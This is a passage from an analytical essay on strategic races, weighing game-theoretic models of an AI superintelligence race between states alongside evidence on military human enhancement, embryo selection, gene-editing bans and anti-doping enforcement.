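If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to cancel the expected benefit of racing. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, disaster must be about 5.7 times as bad, rather than 1.6 times.

### What if the rival will race anyway?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not deter states from racing. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and a state that doesn't deploy AGI must expect its rival to do so. A disaster would hurt a state whether or not it raced, as with the firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If both states are equally careful, the expected harm is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice, and both may deploy AGI even though they expect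 to be worse off as a result. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows with the severity of the potential disaster.

Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough danger makes cooperation stable, which seems to contradict Tan. But in their model, too, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. They consider a choice made before the race, when both countries can still hold back, while Tan considers what happens after that chance has gone.

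Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it should build superintelligence. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5%, the United States should refrain.

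The answer also depends on whether conquest is as bad as extinction. If the United States thought Chinese dominance only half as bad as extinction, and was sure that China would keep control, the two options in the original example would be equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, but that this can also make racing more tempting, because losing the race becomes less frightening. Leaders may not share this preference, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

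### Would winning bring domination?

The case for racing is weaker if superintelligence would not give a state a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defense. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect any advantage to be brief because spies would steal the technology.

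The benefits of AGI could also come gradually. Katzke and Futerman think a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that being first to develop it might then matter less. A country could then recover from coming second.

These doubts also weaken parts of the Manhattan Trap, since a rival has less reason to attack if it can catch up later. The danger of losing control remains, because it could arise without any state gaining a decisive lead.

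### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous, because it might encourage the competition it describes. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, say that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that help them compete. Some people who tell the story probably believe it.

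The evidence that China is racing is thin. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites Alibaba as evidence of a race, because the Chinese company's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese firm wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government has made it a national goal. However, China's public behavior can't rule out a secret program.

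In a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, objects to comparing AI development to an arms race. She argues that one side can win an arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, knowing the ice might break, because someone else might sprint less carefully. Grace adds that investors and researchers may gain a great deal from winning even if most people don't care which company comes first, and that talk of a race then makes these private interests look like a public necessity.

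### Which beliefs decide the matter?

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on *C*, the cost of losing control, and leave differing beliefs to future work. But their thresholds suggest what would happen if two equally capable states disagreed and each knew the other's view. Suppose *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If one state puts *C* at 3 and the other at 1, the second will race whatever the first does, so the first will race too. If one puts *C* at 10 and the other at 3, the first will pause whatever the second does, and the second will then prefer to pause too. A moderately worried state may therefore pause if its rival is very worried, but race if its rival dismisses the danger.

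Leaders may well dismiss the risk of disaster, or care more about winning. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat aging might value winning as much as he fears disaster. Under the essay's formula, restraint becomes the better choice for such a leader only when the risk reaches 50%.

Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving toward restraint. They cite warnings from AI researchers, polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that governments would give up a possible advantage, especially since the American plan to win the race came later.

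Agreement about the danger may not be enough to prevent a race either, if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. At most one of them can be right, but both may act on the belief. Suppose a state believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control and its rival only 80%, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Coming first is then worth 100 on top of the prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the leaders who fear AI most could have the strongest reason to race.

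A state's most important belief is therefore about what its rival will do if the state holds back. A state that is sure its rival will race has reason to race even when the risk of disaster is high, unless it thinks disaster would be many times worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody should treat the rival's choice as fixed, since racing makes the rival more likely to race. Governments can also gather evidence about a rival's conduct by watching its data centers, but nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

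## Is there a race to enhance people?

Armed forces spend money on human enhancement research, and some parents already choose embryos partly for their predicted intelligence, but there is much less evidence of an arms race. Enhancement research is harder for governments to monitor than a rival's data centers, because it can take place in ordinary hospitals and laboratories.

### What armed forces use and fund

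*Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022) points out that soldiers have long taken opioids and amphetamines for an edge in battle. A unit that can stay alert for 48 hours doesn't have to leave the fight to rest. But amphetamines also caused addiction and other health problems in past wars, which Davis and colleagues treat as a warning about newer drugs. They also report that the US Air Force is working on ways to counter fatigue.

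Exoskeletons are wearable machines that add strength or endurance. In the early 2010s, US Special Operations Command began developing an armored suit called TALOS, with built-in sensors and communications. It put the project on hold in 2019 because the original goal was "too far ahead of what's possible", according to *Superhumans*, a study for the US Navy (Broyles, 2020). The command kept some of the parts, such as lighter body armor. Russia has developed powered and unpowered exoskeletons, and France and South Korea also support work on them. If a powered suit's battery dies during a mission, the soldier may be worse off than one who trained to carry the load unaided.

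Brain-computer interfaces are at an earlier stage. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has invested in brain technology since the 1970s, and one of its programs aims to develop an interface that needs no surgery. In *Technological Approaches to Human Performance Enhancement*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Department, Blumenthal, Hottes and colleagues (2021) expected technologies that read brain activity to become available in five to ten years. They finished their research in 2020, so they meant 2025 to 2030. The only devices they found already in use were wearables such as fitness trackers.

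They thought gene editing would take at least ten years to become a reliable way to enhance people, because most useful traits depend on many genes. For example, a 2019 study of 1.3 million people linked insomnia to 202 regions of the genome and suggested that more than 900 genes were involved, but it didn't show which DNA changes would cure insomnia. Anyone hoping to edit soldiers to need less sleep would face the same difficulty.

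American spending on enhancement looks modest for a country in a race. The Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for biotechnology in fiscal year 2023, but biotechnology also includes medicines, materials and sensors, and Broyles found that these made up most of the work in DARPA's biology office. Davis and colleagues put biotechnology research at less than 4% of DARPA's 2024 budget. They also complain that promising inventions stall between the laboratory and the field because no single office is in charge of enhancement.

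### How good is the evidence about China and Russia?

Davis and colleagues believe that China is advancing quickly because its programs are centralized and its ethical limits are looser. They write that Chinese institutions are "reportedly" pursuing gene editing and brain-computer interfaces for soldiers, and that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030.

These claims are weakly supported. The forecast for 2030 goes back to a 2019 post on a US Army blog. Most of the other references on China date from 2019 to 2021, and one is a newspaper editorial. Blumenthal and colleagues, Broyles, and Favaro and Schwarz describe similar Chinese ambitions, but all of them, like Davis and colleagues, cite the analyst Elsa Kania. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent investigations would be.

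Kania's work gives good evidence that the Chinese military is interested in human enhancement. According to Broyles, who draws on it, Chinese military writers emphasize biotechnology, the Central Military Commission has funded projects on human performance enhancement, and military hospitals have taken part in trials of gene-editing therapies. But a hospital that tests a therapy is treating patients, and a funded project may never produce anything that soldiers can use. Spending is also hard to interpret. Davis and colleagues put the cost of China's national brain-science project at between $0.5 billion and $7 billion, and much of brain science has nothing to do with soldiers.

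Less is known about Russia. President Putin said in 2017 that a genetically modified human might be "worse than a nuclear bomb", but Davis and colleagues think Russia is unlikely to make breakthroughs in gene editing or exoskeletons because its economy and science base are too weak. They think it is more likely to use stimulants and painkillers in ways that other armies would not.

All of these studies rely on public sources, so they can't rule out a secret program in any of the three countries. That uncertainty alone can encourage a race. Davis and colleagues want the United States to spend much more on enhancement, and warn that "delay is decline". Chinese planners could take this advice as evidence that America is racing, much as Americans now take Chinese military journals as evidence that China is.

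Favaro and Schwarz leave open whether an arms race in enhancement has already begun. They say the United States, China and Russia are watching one another closely, and they warn against hype. The public record fits a period of research and mutual suspicion better than a race, because no army is known to have fielded an enhancement that its rivals had to match.

### How embryo selection works

Genetic enhancement has gone further in fertility clinics than in armies, because embryo selection doesn't require changing DNA. In a typical round of in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic collects 10 to 20 eggs, fertilizes the mature ones and grows the embryos for five or six days. It then removes a few cells from each embryo. A company uses the DNA in those cells to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence.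 The parents can then ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

Embryos from the same parents differ because each inherits a different mixture of the parents' genes. The average benefit of choosing the best one, compared with choosing at random, is

expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread of predicted scores among sibling embryos.

The spread is a standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average. The expected best of *n* draws is how many standard deviations above average the highest-scoring of *n* embryos is expected to be. If scores follow a bell curve, this is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Each extra embryo therefore helps less, and going from ten to a hundred increases the gain by only about 63%.

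Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known estimate of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points in the population and about 7 to 11 among siblings. They chose a cautious 7.5, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Selecting the best of ten embryos would give an expected gain of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points.

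This assumes that a nearly ideal test detects the whole 7.5-point spread, that the parents have ten healthy embryos, and that the best one becomes a child.

### What real predictors can do

An actual polygenic score captures only part of the difference between siblings. The spread of its predictions is roughly

15 × *r* × 0.71,

where *r* measures how well differences in the score predict differences in IQ within a family, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The 0.71 is there because siblings' scores vary only about 71% as much as strangers' scores do.

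*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos by testing common genetic variants could gain at most about 9 IQ points. The best genetic score available in 2016 could gain only about 3.

Predictors have since improved a great deal. In April 2026, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reported on a new score, which researchers had tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Within families, *r* was 0.36 for results on a reasoning test. That test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results, so it understates how well the score predicts a person's underlying ability. After correcting for this, the researchers put *r* at 0.46. The formula turns these estimates into the following gains in IQ points:

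| Predictor | Spread among siblings | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (2014) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Best score in 2016 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2026 score, on the short test | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 2026 score, corrected for test error | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The corrected estimate is close to the claims of Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight promises about six extra points from five embryos.

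Comparing siblings answers one of the main criticisms of such scores. The historian Emily Merchant argues in a UC Davis magazine that scores built from schooling data may reflect children's family circumstances rather than their intelligence. But siblings usually grow up in the same home, and the 2026 score kept about 88% of its predictive power when the researchers compared siblings instead of strangers.

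There are other reasons for doubt. The company behind the 2026 score keeps its exact method secret because it sells a product based on that method, and one of the paper's three reviewers strongly recommended rejection unless the company disclosed the details. The siblings in the British test were all of European ancestry, and polygenic scores usually work less well for other groups. Nobody has followed selected embryos to adulthood, since the first baby from this kind of selection was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the data comes from modeling rather than actual pregnancies.

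Losses during fertility treatment also remove much of the benefit. Patients typically have about five embryos rather than ten, and the best one may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modeled these losses for two groups of patients and found average gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. The 2026 score's predictions vary about two and a half times as much among siblings as the 2016 score's did, so using it might raise the gains to between one and two points.

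Iterated embryo selection could produce far larger gains. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat, adding to the gains each round. Nobody can do this with human cells yet, and the children might be only distantly related to the people raising them. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

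### Could parents end up racing?

Parents could feel the same pressure as states. A clever child may grow up to invent things that help everyone, but part of the benefit of a high IQ is competitive. A selective university has a fixed number of places, so each family may fear that its child will fall behind. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use genome editing reluctantly, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Parents could use embryo selection reluctantly too.

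For now, the burden of IVF limits any race to enhance people. IVF accounted for only 2.6% of US births in 2023. In the United States it costs about $15,000, involves weeks of hormones and two minor operations, and often fails. Couples who already need IVF can add embryo scores fairly cheaply; one company charges $3,250 for five embryos. Everyone else would have to go through IVF for a gain of a few IQ points at best.

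The companies are already competing, however. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first two sellers of polygenic embryo tests refused to predict traits such as IQ, but a third company, Nucleus, then offered to do so. Herasight entered the market about a month later and attacked the accuracy of its rivals' tests. Such competition may expose exaggerated claims, but customers have little other protection. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies use it to select embryos.

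### A race with two technologies

States have to decide how much to spend on enhancement when they could spend the same money on AI. Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, offers a simple model of this choice. Two powers, A and B, each have a budget of 1 in every period and divide it between AI and enhancement. Their spending builds up capabilities over time. At the end, A's payoff is

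α (if A leads in AI by more than Δ_AI) + β (if A leads in enhancement by more than Δ_HE) − C.

Here α is the value of dominating in AI, β is the value of dominating in enhancement, and C is the cost of A's investments, including their risks. The two Δs are thresholds below which a lead is worth nothing.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each power has a budget of 1, spends all of it in a single period, and gets one unit of capability per unit spent. Dominance is worth 3 in AI and 1 in enhancement, and requires a lead of more than 0.3. If A spends everything on AI, B can't overtake it there, but B can spend 0.4 on enhancement and the rest on AI. A then dominates AI with a lead of 0.4 and earns 3, while B dominates enhancement with the same lead and earns 1.

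This peaceful result arises because Klerx's formula subtracts nothing from a power's payoff when its rival dominates. But Klerx warns that fear of a rival's advantage could lead both sides to overinvest, as in a prisoner's dilemma. We can add that fear to the example by subtracting 3 from a power's payoff if its rival dominates in AI, and 1 if its rival dominates in enhancement. B's strategy would now leave it with −2, so it does better to match A's spending on AI and get 0. Both powers then spend everything on AI and nothing on enhancement, and neither gains a lead.

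Klerx's model illustrates how the choices depend on one another. In the model, a state that values AI much more than enhancement may neglect enhancement even while it fears its rival. Klerx doesn't estimate α, β, the costs or the thresholds, so the model can't show whether a race exists or predict who would win it.

### Two very different speeds

AI also improves much faster than genetic enhancement. A child born in 2028 will start work around 2050, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. Companies can also run a new model on thousands of machines at once, whereas a genetic improvement can spread only as fast as people have children. If a generation of AI takes six months, there will be 44 generations between 2028 and 2050. At a 10% gain per generation, an example Chalmers uses, AI in 2050 would be about 66 times as capable as in 2028. The 10% figure is only illustrative,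 but even a much slower rate of improvement would leave genetic enhancement far behind.

Iterated embryo selection wouldn't remove the delay. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that stem cells could become mature sperm and eggs in six months or less, so a dozen rounds might take up to six years, and the resulting child would still have to grow up. Drugs and brain-computer interfaces are faster because they can act on adults, but no existing drug or device offers gains close to those people hope for from repeated selection.

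Klerx suggests that the races in AI and human enhancement could speed each other up, because AI can help scientists discover drugs and cognitively enhanced scientists might advance AI. AI can start speeding up enhancement immediately, but genetically enhanced children would have to grow up before they could work on AI. AI is therefore likely to speed up enhancement long before genetic enhancement can do much for AI.

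AI could also create a military demand for enhancement. As machines make faster decisions, the people working with them become the slowest part of the system, and brain-computer interfaces could help them keep up. Favaro and Schwarz worry about what this would mean for nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, took a moment to think and rightly concluded that it was a false alarm. If the system had sent its warning directly into his brain, he might have had less chance to question it, or might even have mistaken the machine's judgment for his own. But some enhancements, such as sensors that detect when a missile crew is exhausted, could make accidents less likely.

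AI might also make enhanced soldiers less useful. An army has less reason to enhance its soldiers if machines can do their jobs. Davis and colleagues expect rivals to look for ways to counter enhanced soldiers, perhaps by relying more on autonomous weapons.

### Could enhanced people make AI safer?

Some supporters of genetic enhancement see it as a defense against runaway AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering, told Undark that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this. The idea is at least a decade old. In *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that iterated embryo selection might be one of the few ways to raise human intelligence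 enough to matter.

Ordinary embryo selection would produce few extra researchers. Suppose it had added an average of 7 IQ points to all of the roughly 96,000 American children born through IVF in 2023, and that they would otherwise have resembled the general population. The number with an IQ above 145 would have risen from about 130 to about 550. But all US births that year should produce about 5,000 people at that level, so selection would increase the total by only about 8%. If losses during IVF cut the average gain to 1.5 points, the increase would be about 1%. People who want enhancement to help with AI safety are therefore more interested in iterated selection or in editing many genes at once, although experts doubt that editing would work for a trait as complex as intelligence.

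It is also unclear whether smarter people would make AI safer. They might be wiser and solve safety problems that today's researchers can't. But some of them would work on making AI more powerful, and MIRI worried that this work could benefit more than safety research. It reasoned that many people can build powerful AI by working on separate parts in parallel, while safety research is harder to divide. If so, having more talented researchers would speed up AI more than safety. This objection is less convincing if enhancement mainly improves the best researchers, because a hard problem that can't be divided may need one exceptional mind. But even if enhancement helped both kinds of work equally, powerful AI would arrive sooner, leaving society less time to prepare.

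The biggest objection is that if runaway AI is possible before 2050, children born in 2028 will be too young to help prevent it. One reply is that AI may develop more slowly than people expect, so it would be foolish to rule out a remedy that takes decades. Another is that people will need to oversee AI long after the first dangerous systems appear, provided they survive those systems. Neither reply answers the objection if the decisive mistake comes early.

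Supporters could also argue that governments should slow AI down until the enhanced generation is ready. Enhancement would then be a possible use for the time gained by slowing AI, rather than a substitute for slowing it. If governments paused AI in 2027, they would have to maintain the pause for more than two decades before children born in 2028 could contribute much to research. Waiting for iterated embryo selection to become possible first would make the pause even longer.

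## Have bans on enhancement held?

Editing embryos to raise a more intelligent generation would be illegal today in the United States and many other countries. Sports bodies ban performance-enhancing drugs. Both kinds of ban go back decades, so they give some evidence of how well bans hold when people could gain by cheating. Only one scientist has announced the birth of gene-edited babies, but an anonymous survey suggests that at least three in ten competitors at one world athletics championship had doped in the previous year.

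### A patchwork of laws

No law bans heritable genome editing worldwide. The Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, from the late 1990s, comes closest to an international ban. It permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. But it binds only the states that ratify it. Jamie Metzl's essay *Brave New World War*, which calls for a stronger treaty, puts their number at 21 by 2008.

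The United Nations has managed less. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit human cloning and any genetic engineering that might be contrary to human dignity. China, India, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among its opponents. Metzl notes that many of the opponents saw themselves as leaders in the life sciences, so the countries most able to do what the declaration condemned were often the ones that rejected it.

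The American ban is a clause of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical trial that involves edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban would lapse if Congress left the clause out. NPR (August 2025) reported that some observers thought the ban could change because the Trump administration favors deregulation and supports IVF.

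An older provision bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with a few narrow exceptions, but private donors can still pay for it. Patent licenses can also restrict embryo editing. The Broad Institute, a research center that licenses two of the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licenses prohibit heritable editing. A company selling edited embryos may therefore need permission from a patent holder as well as a government.

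### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third child. According to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, He and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

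The punishment was severe, but it came after the births, and the children may one day pass their edited genes to their own children. The forgery also exposed a weakness in ethics review, which relies on documents supplied by the people under review.

Nobody has publicly claimed to have made another edited baby. The prison sentence may have deterred other scientists, or they may have seen little to gain from an experiment that most of their colleagues condemned. Other edited babies could also have been born in secret, since the world learned of the twins only after their birth.

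### Is the technology ready?

CRISPR, the tool used on the twins, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. Scientists then rely on the cell to repair the cut in the way they want. The repair can go wrong, and CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed evidence of edits outside the target.

Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but they don't solve a second problem, mosaicism. An edit often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or changes them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so the tested cells may look perfect while others are damaged. In 2020 a commission of the American and British science academies found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before pregnancy.

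Research reported in 2026 shows how much gene-editing tools have improved. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited single-cell human embryos with base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team targeted a gene that regulates cholesterol and two that affect hemoglobin, and did not intend any of the embryos for pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the researchers found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, and few small changes. But the embryos survived only if the team delivered the editing tool as a protein, and stopped developing if it used RNA instead. Most of the edited embryos were also mosaics, meaning that their cells were not all genetically identical, and the researchers called clinical use premature.

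The ban on federal funding didn't prevent this work, because the money came from a private American foundation, a genetic testing company and sources in Prague and South Korea. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. She fears the work could lead to enhancement. Egli disagrees because the method proved toxic to embryos, a risk nobody could justify without a medical need. The agreement didn't restrain scientists in other countries, and researchers in China have used base editing on embryos since 2017.

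Scientific bodies and researchers have repeatedly asked for more time, but their appeals have no legal force. The organizers of a 2023 international summit said that nobody had yet established the safety of heritable editing and that public debate was unfinished. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade". *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) renewed the call for a moratorium in August 2026. It proposes at least ten years, citing little medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

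### Companies look for a way through

Several companies think embryo editing could come sooner. Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from backers including the family office of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long said that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. She also reported that its executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

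Two competitors, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Bootstrap Bio in California, closed before they got that far. Both shut down within about a year of announcing their plans, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap had considered trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical research. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started a successor called Origin Genomics in March 2026 and has said it will operate only in the United States. By September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

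These companies mostly talk about preventing disease, but few couples need embryo editing for that. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, about one embryo in four will inherit the disease, and a clinic can implant one of the others. Editing is the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year.

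A business that needs more customers than that would have to edit embryos when parents could use screening instead, or sell enhancement. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, made this argument at a 2025 conference in Berkeley, where one of his slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He thought that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. He was estimating how soon someone could try, and a reckless company could do so long before the risks are understood, which is what the three societies were estimating.

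### A treaty modeled on nuclear non-proliferation

Metzl, a former US National Security Council staff member, foresaw this problem in 2008. He imagined that China might develop genetically modified people who were more inventive and could work longer hours. Other countries could accept a relative decline, start their own programs or try to stop China's, possibly by force. Those countries might not be willing to wait 30 years to see how the first experiment turned out.

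Metzl proposed a Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to help those states develop peaceful nuclear energy. Under Metzl's treaty, scientifically advanced states would share basic genetic science, and in return every member would follow rules banning reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes to embryos.

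States would have to write the rules into their own law when they ratified the treaty. Students from member states might get priority in genetics programs abroad, and members' research grants couldn't go to institutions in countries that stayed out. A state that allowed systematic violations might face stiff economic sanctions. A committee of experts and ethicists would report on each country every year, and members would regularly renegotiate the list of abuses as the science changed.

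Metzl answers two objections. The first is that countries should settle their own standards before negotiating a common one. He replies that the science is moving too fast for this, and that many governments will face the issue before they or their citizens can assess it properly. The second is that opponents of legitimate research, such as religious critics of stem-cell work, could use the treaty to obstruct the whole field. Metzl accepts that this danger is real, but thinks a permissive treaty would keep the most advanced countries involved. He warns that the system would collapse if enforcement were too aggressive, so it is hard to see when anyone would use the economic sanctions he proposes against a major power.

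The bargain is also weaker than the nuclear one. Scientists publish much of their genetic research, so a country can learn a lot without joining. The states most likely to start a race already have advanced laboratories and would gain little from shared science.

More fundamentally, the treaty wouldn't clearly forbid enhancement. Metzl thought it would be far harder to agree on which changes improve human life than to agree that changes shouldn't be heritable. Scientists might one day satisfy his rule against heritable changes by adding genes that switch themselves off before reproduction. A state could then enhance each new generation separately without breaking the treaty.

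### What could an inspector check?

Unlike a nuclear weapons program, an embryo-editing program would need little beyond an ordinary IVF clinic. A technician can inject the editing tool into an egg along with the sperm, and Harrington has estimated that the procedure could eventually cost as little as a few thousand dollars. An inspector could examine a clinic's licenses, purchases and patient records, but documents can be forged, as the Chinese case showed.

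The children's DNA would be better evidence. Every child is born with a few dozen mutations that neither parent carries, so one such mutation doesn't prove editing. But the chance that a natural mutation will change any particular letter of the genome is about one in 100 million. If a child had a variant known to strengthen muscles and neither parent had it, an inspector would have good reason to suspect editing. Several such variants in one child would be almost conclusive.

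To use this test, however, inspectors would need DNA from the child and both biological parents, and would have to know which families to examine. Few governments would let foreigners sequence their citizens' newborns. A secret program could also avoid variants already linked to useful traits, though its scientists would then know less about what their edits would do.

Slow detection would do less harm with embryo editing than in most arms races. An edited child needs about two decades to become a scientist or a soldier, so a rival that discovered the program after ten years would still have time to respond. Inspectors could therefore miss the first edited embryo and still prevent a decisive advantage, but they would have to catch it to protect the child or to keep the change out of later generations.

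### The athlete's dilemma

Doping is a harder test of a ban because many of the drugs work and athletes benefit within weeks. The Norwegian scholar Gunnar Breivik analyzed doping with game theory in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kjetil Haugen developed the idea in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004). Both argue that athletes may dope even if all of them would prefer a clean sport.

Suppose two equally good athletes compete for 100 in prize money each year. If both are clean, or both dope, each has an even chance of winning. An athlete who dopes alone is sure to win. Doping also damages an athlete's health, at a cost of 10. With no testing, their average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

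| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| A dopes | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which doping improves each athlete's payoff by 40 whatever the other does.

Testing changes the payoffs. If testers catch a doper with probability *r* and the penalty costs the athlete *c*, doping brings an average loss of *r* × *c*. Staying clean is then the better choice if

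*r* × *c* > 40.

A clean athlete in this example earns 50 a year on average, so a four-year ban costs about 200. It deters doping only if the chance of detection is above 20%. Other chances of detection would require these penalties:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter doping |
|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2,000 |
| 14% | more than 286 |
| 20% | more than 200 |
| 50% | more than 80 |

If the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 40 years of a clean athlete's average winnings to deter doping. Few sporting careers last that long, so a lifetime ban wouldn't be enough unless the athlete also feared disgrace or prosecution. Raising the chance of detection is therefore more promising than lengthening bans. Reducing the prize would also help, because the gain from doping depends on it.

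Some real athletes would rather lose clean than win on drugs, so they don't face this dilemma. Sport probably depends on such people more than the example suggests.

### How many athletes dope?

For decades, only 1% to 2% of athletes' samples have tested positive. That could mean that few athletes dope or that testers miss most of those who do. To find out, a team including Rolf Ulrich and Harrison Pope surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

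Athletes have a reason to lie about doping, so the team used a randomized response technique, which hides the meaning of any one person's answer. In a typical version, each athlete answers one of two questions, chosen by a random event whose outcome only the athlete knows. One question is about doping, and the other is harmless, such as whether a friend was born in the first half of the year. Nobody else can tell which question a "yes" answers, but the researchers know the odds and can estimate what share of the athletes doped.

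For example, suppose two thirds of athletes get the doping question and the rest get the harmless one, to which half will say yes. About 17% of all athletes should then say yes to the harmless question. If 40% say yes in total, the other 23% must be answering the doping question. Since two thirds of athletes got that question, about 35% of those who got it admitted doping.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* estimated that at least 30% of athletes at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year, even after allowing for athletes who might have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5% and 3.6% of biological tests at the two events were positive.

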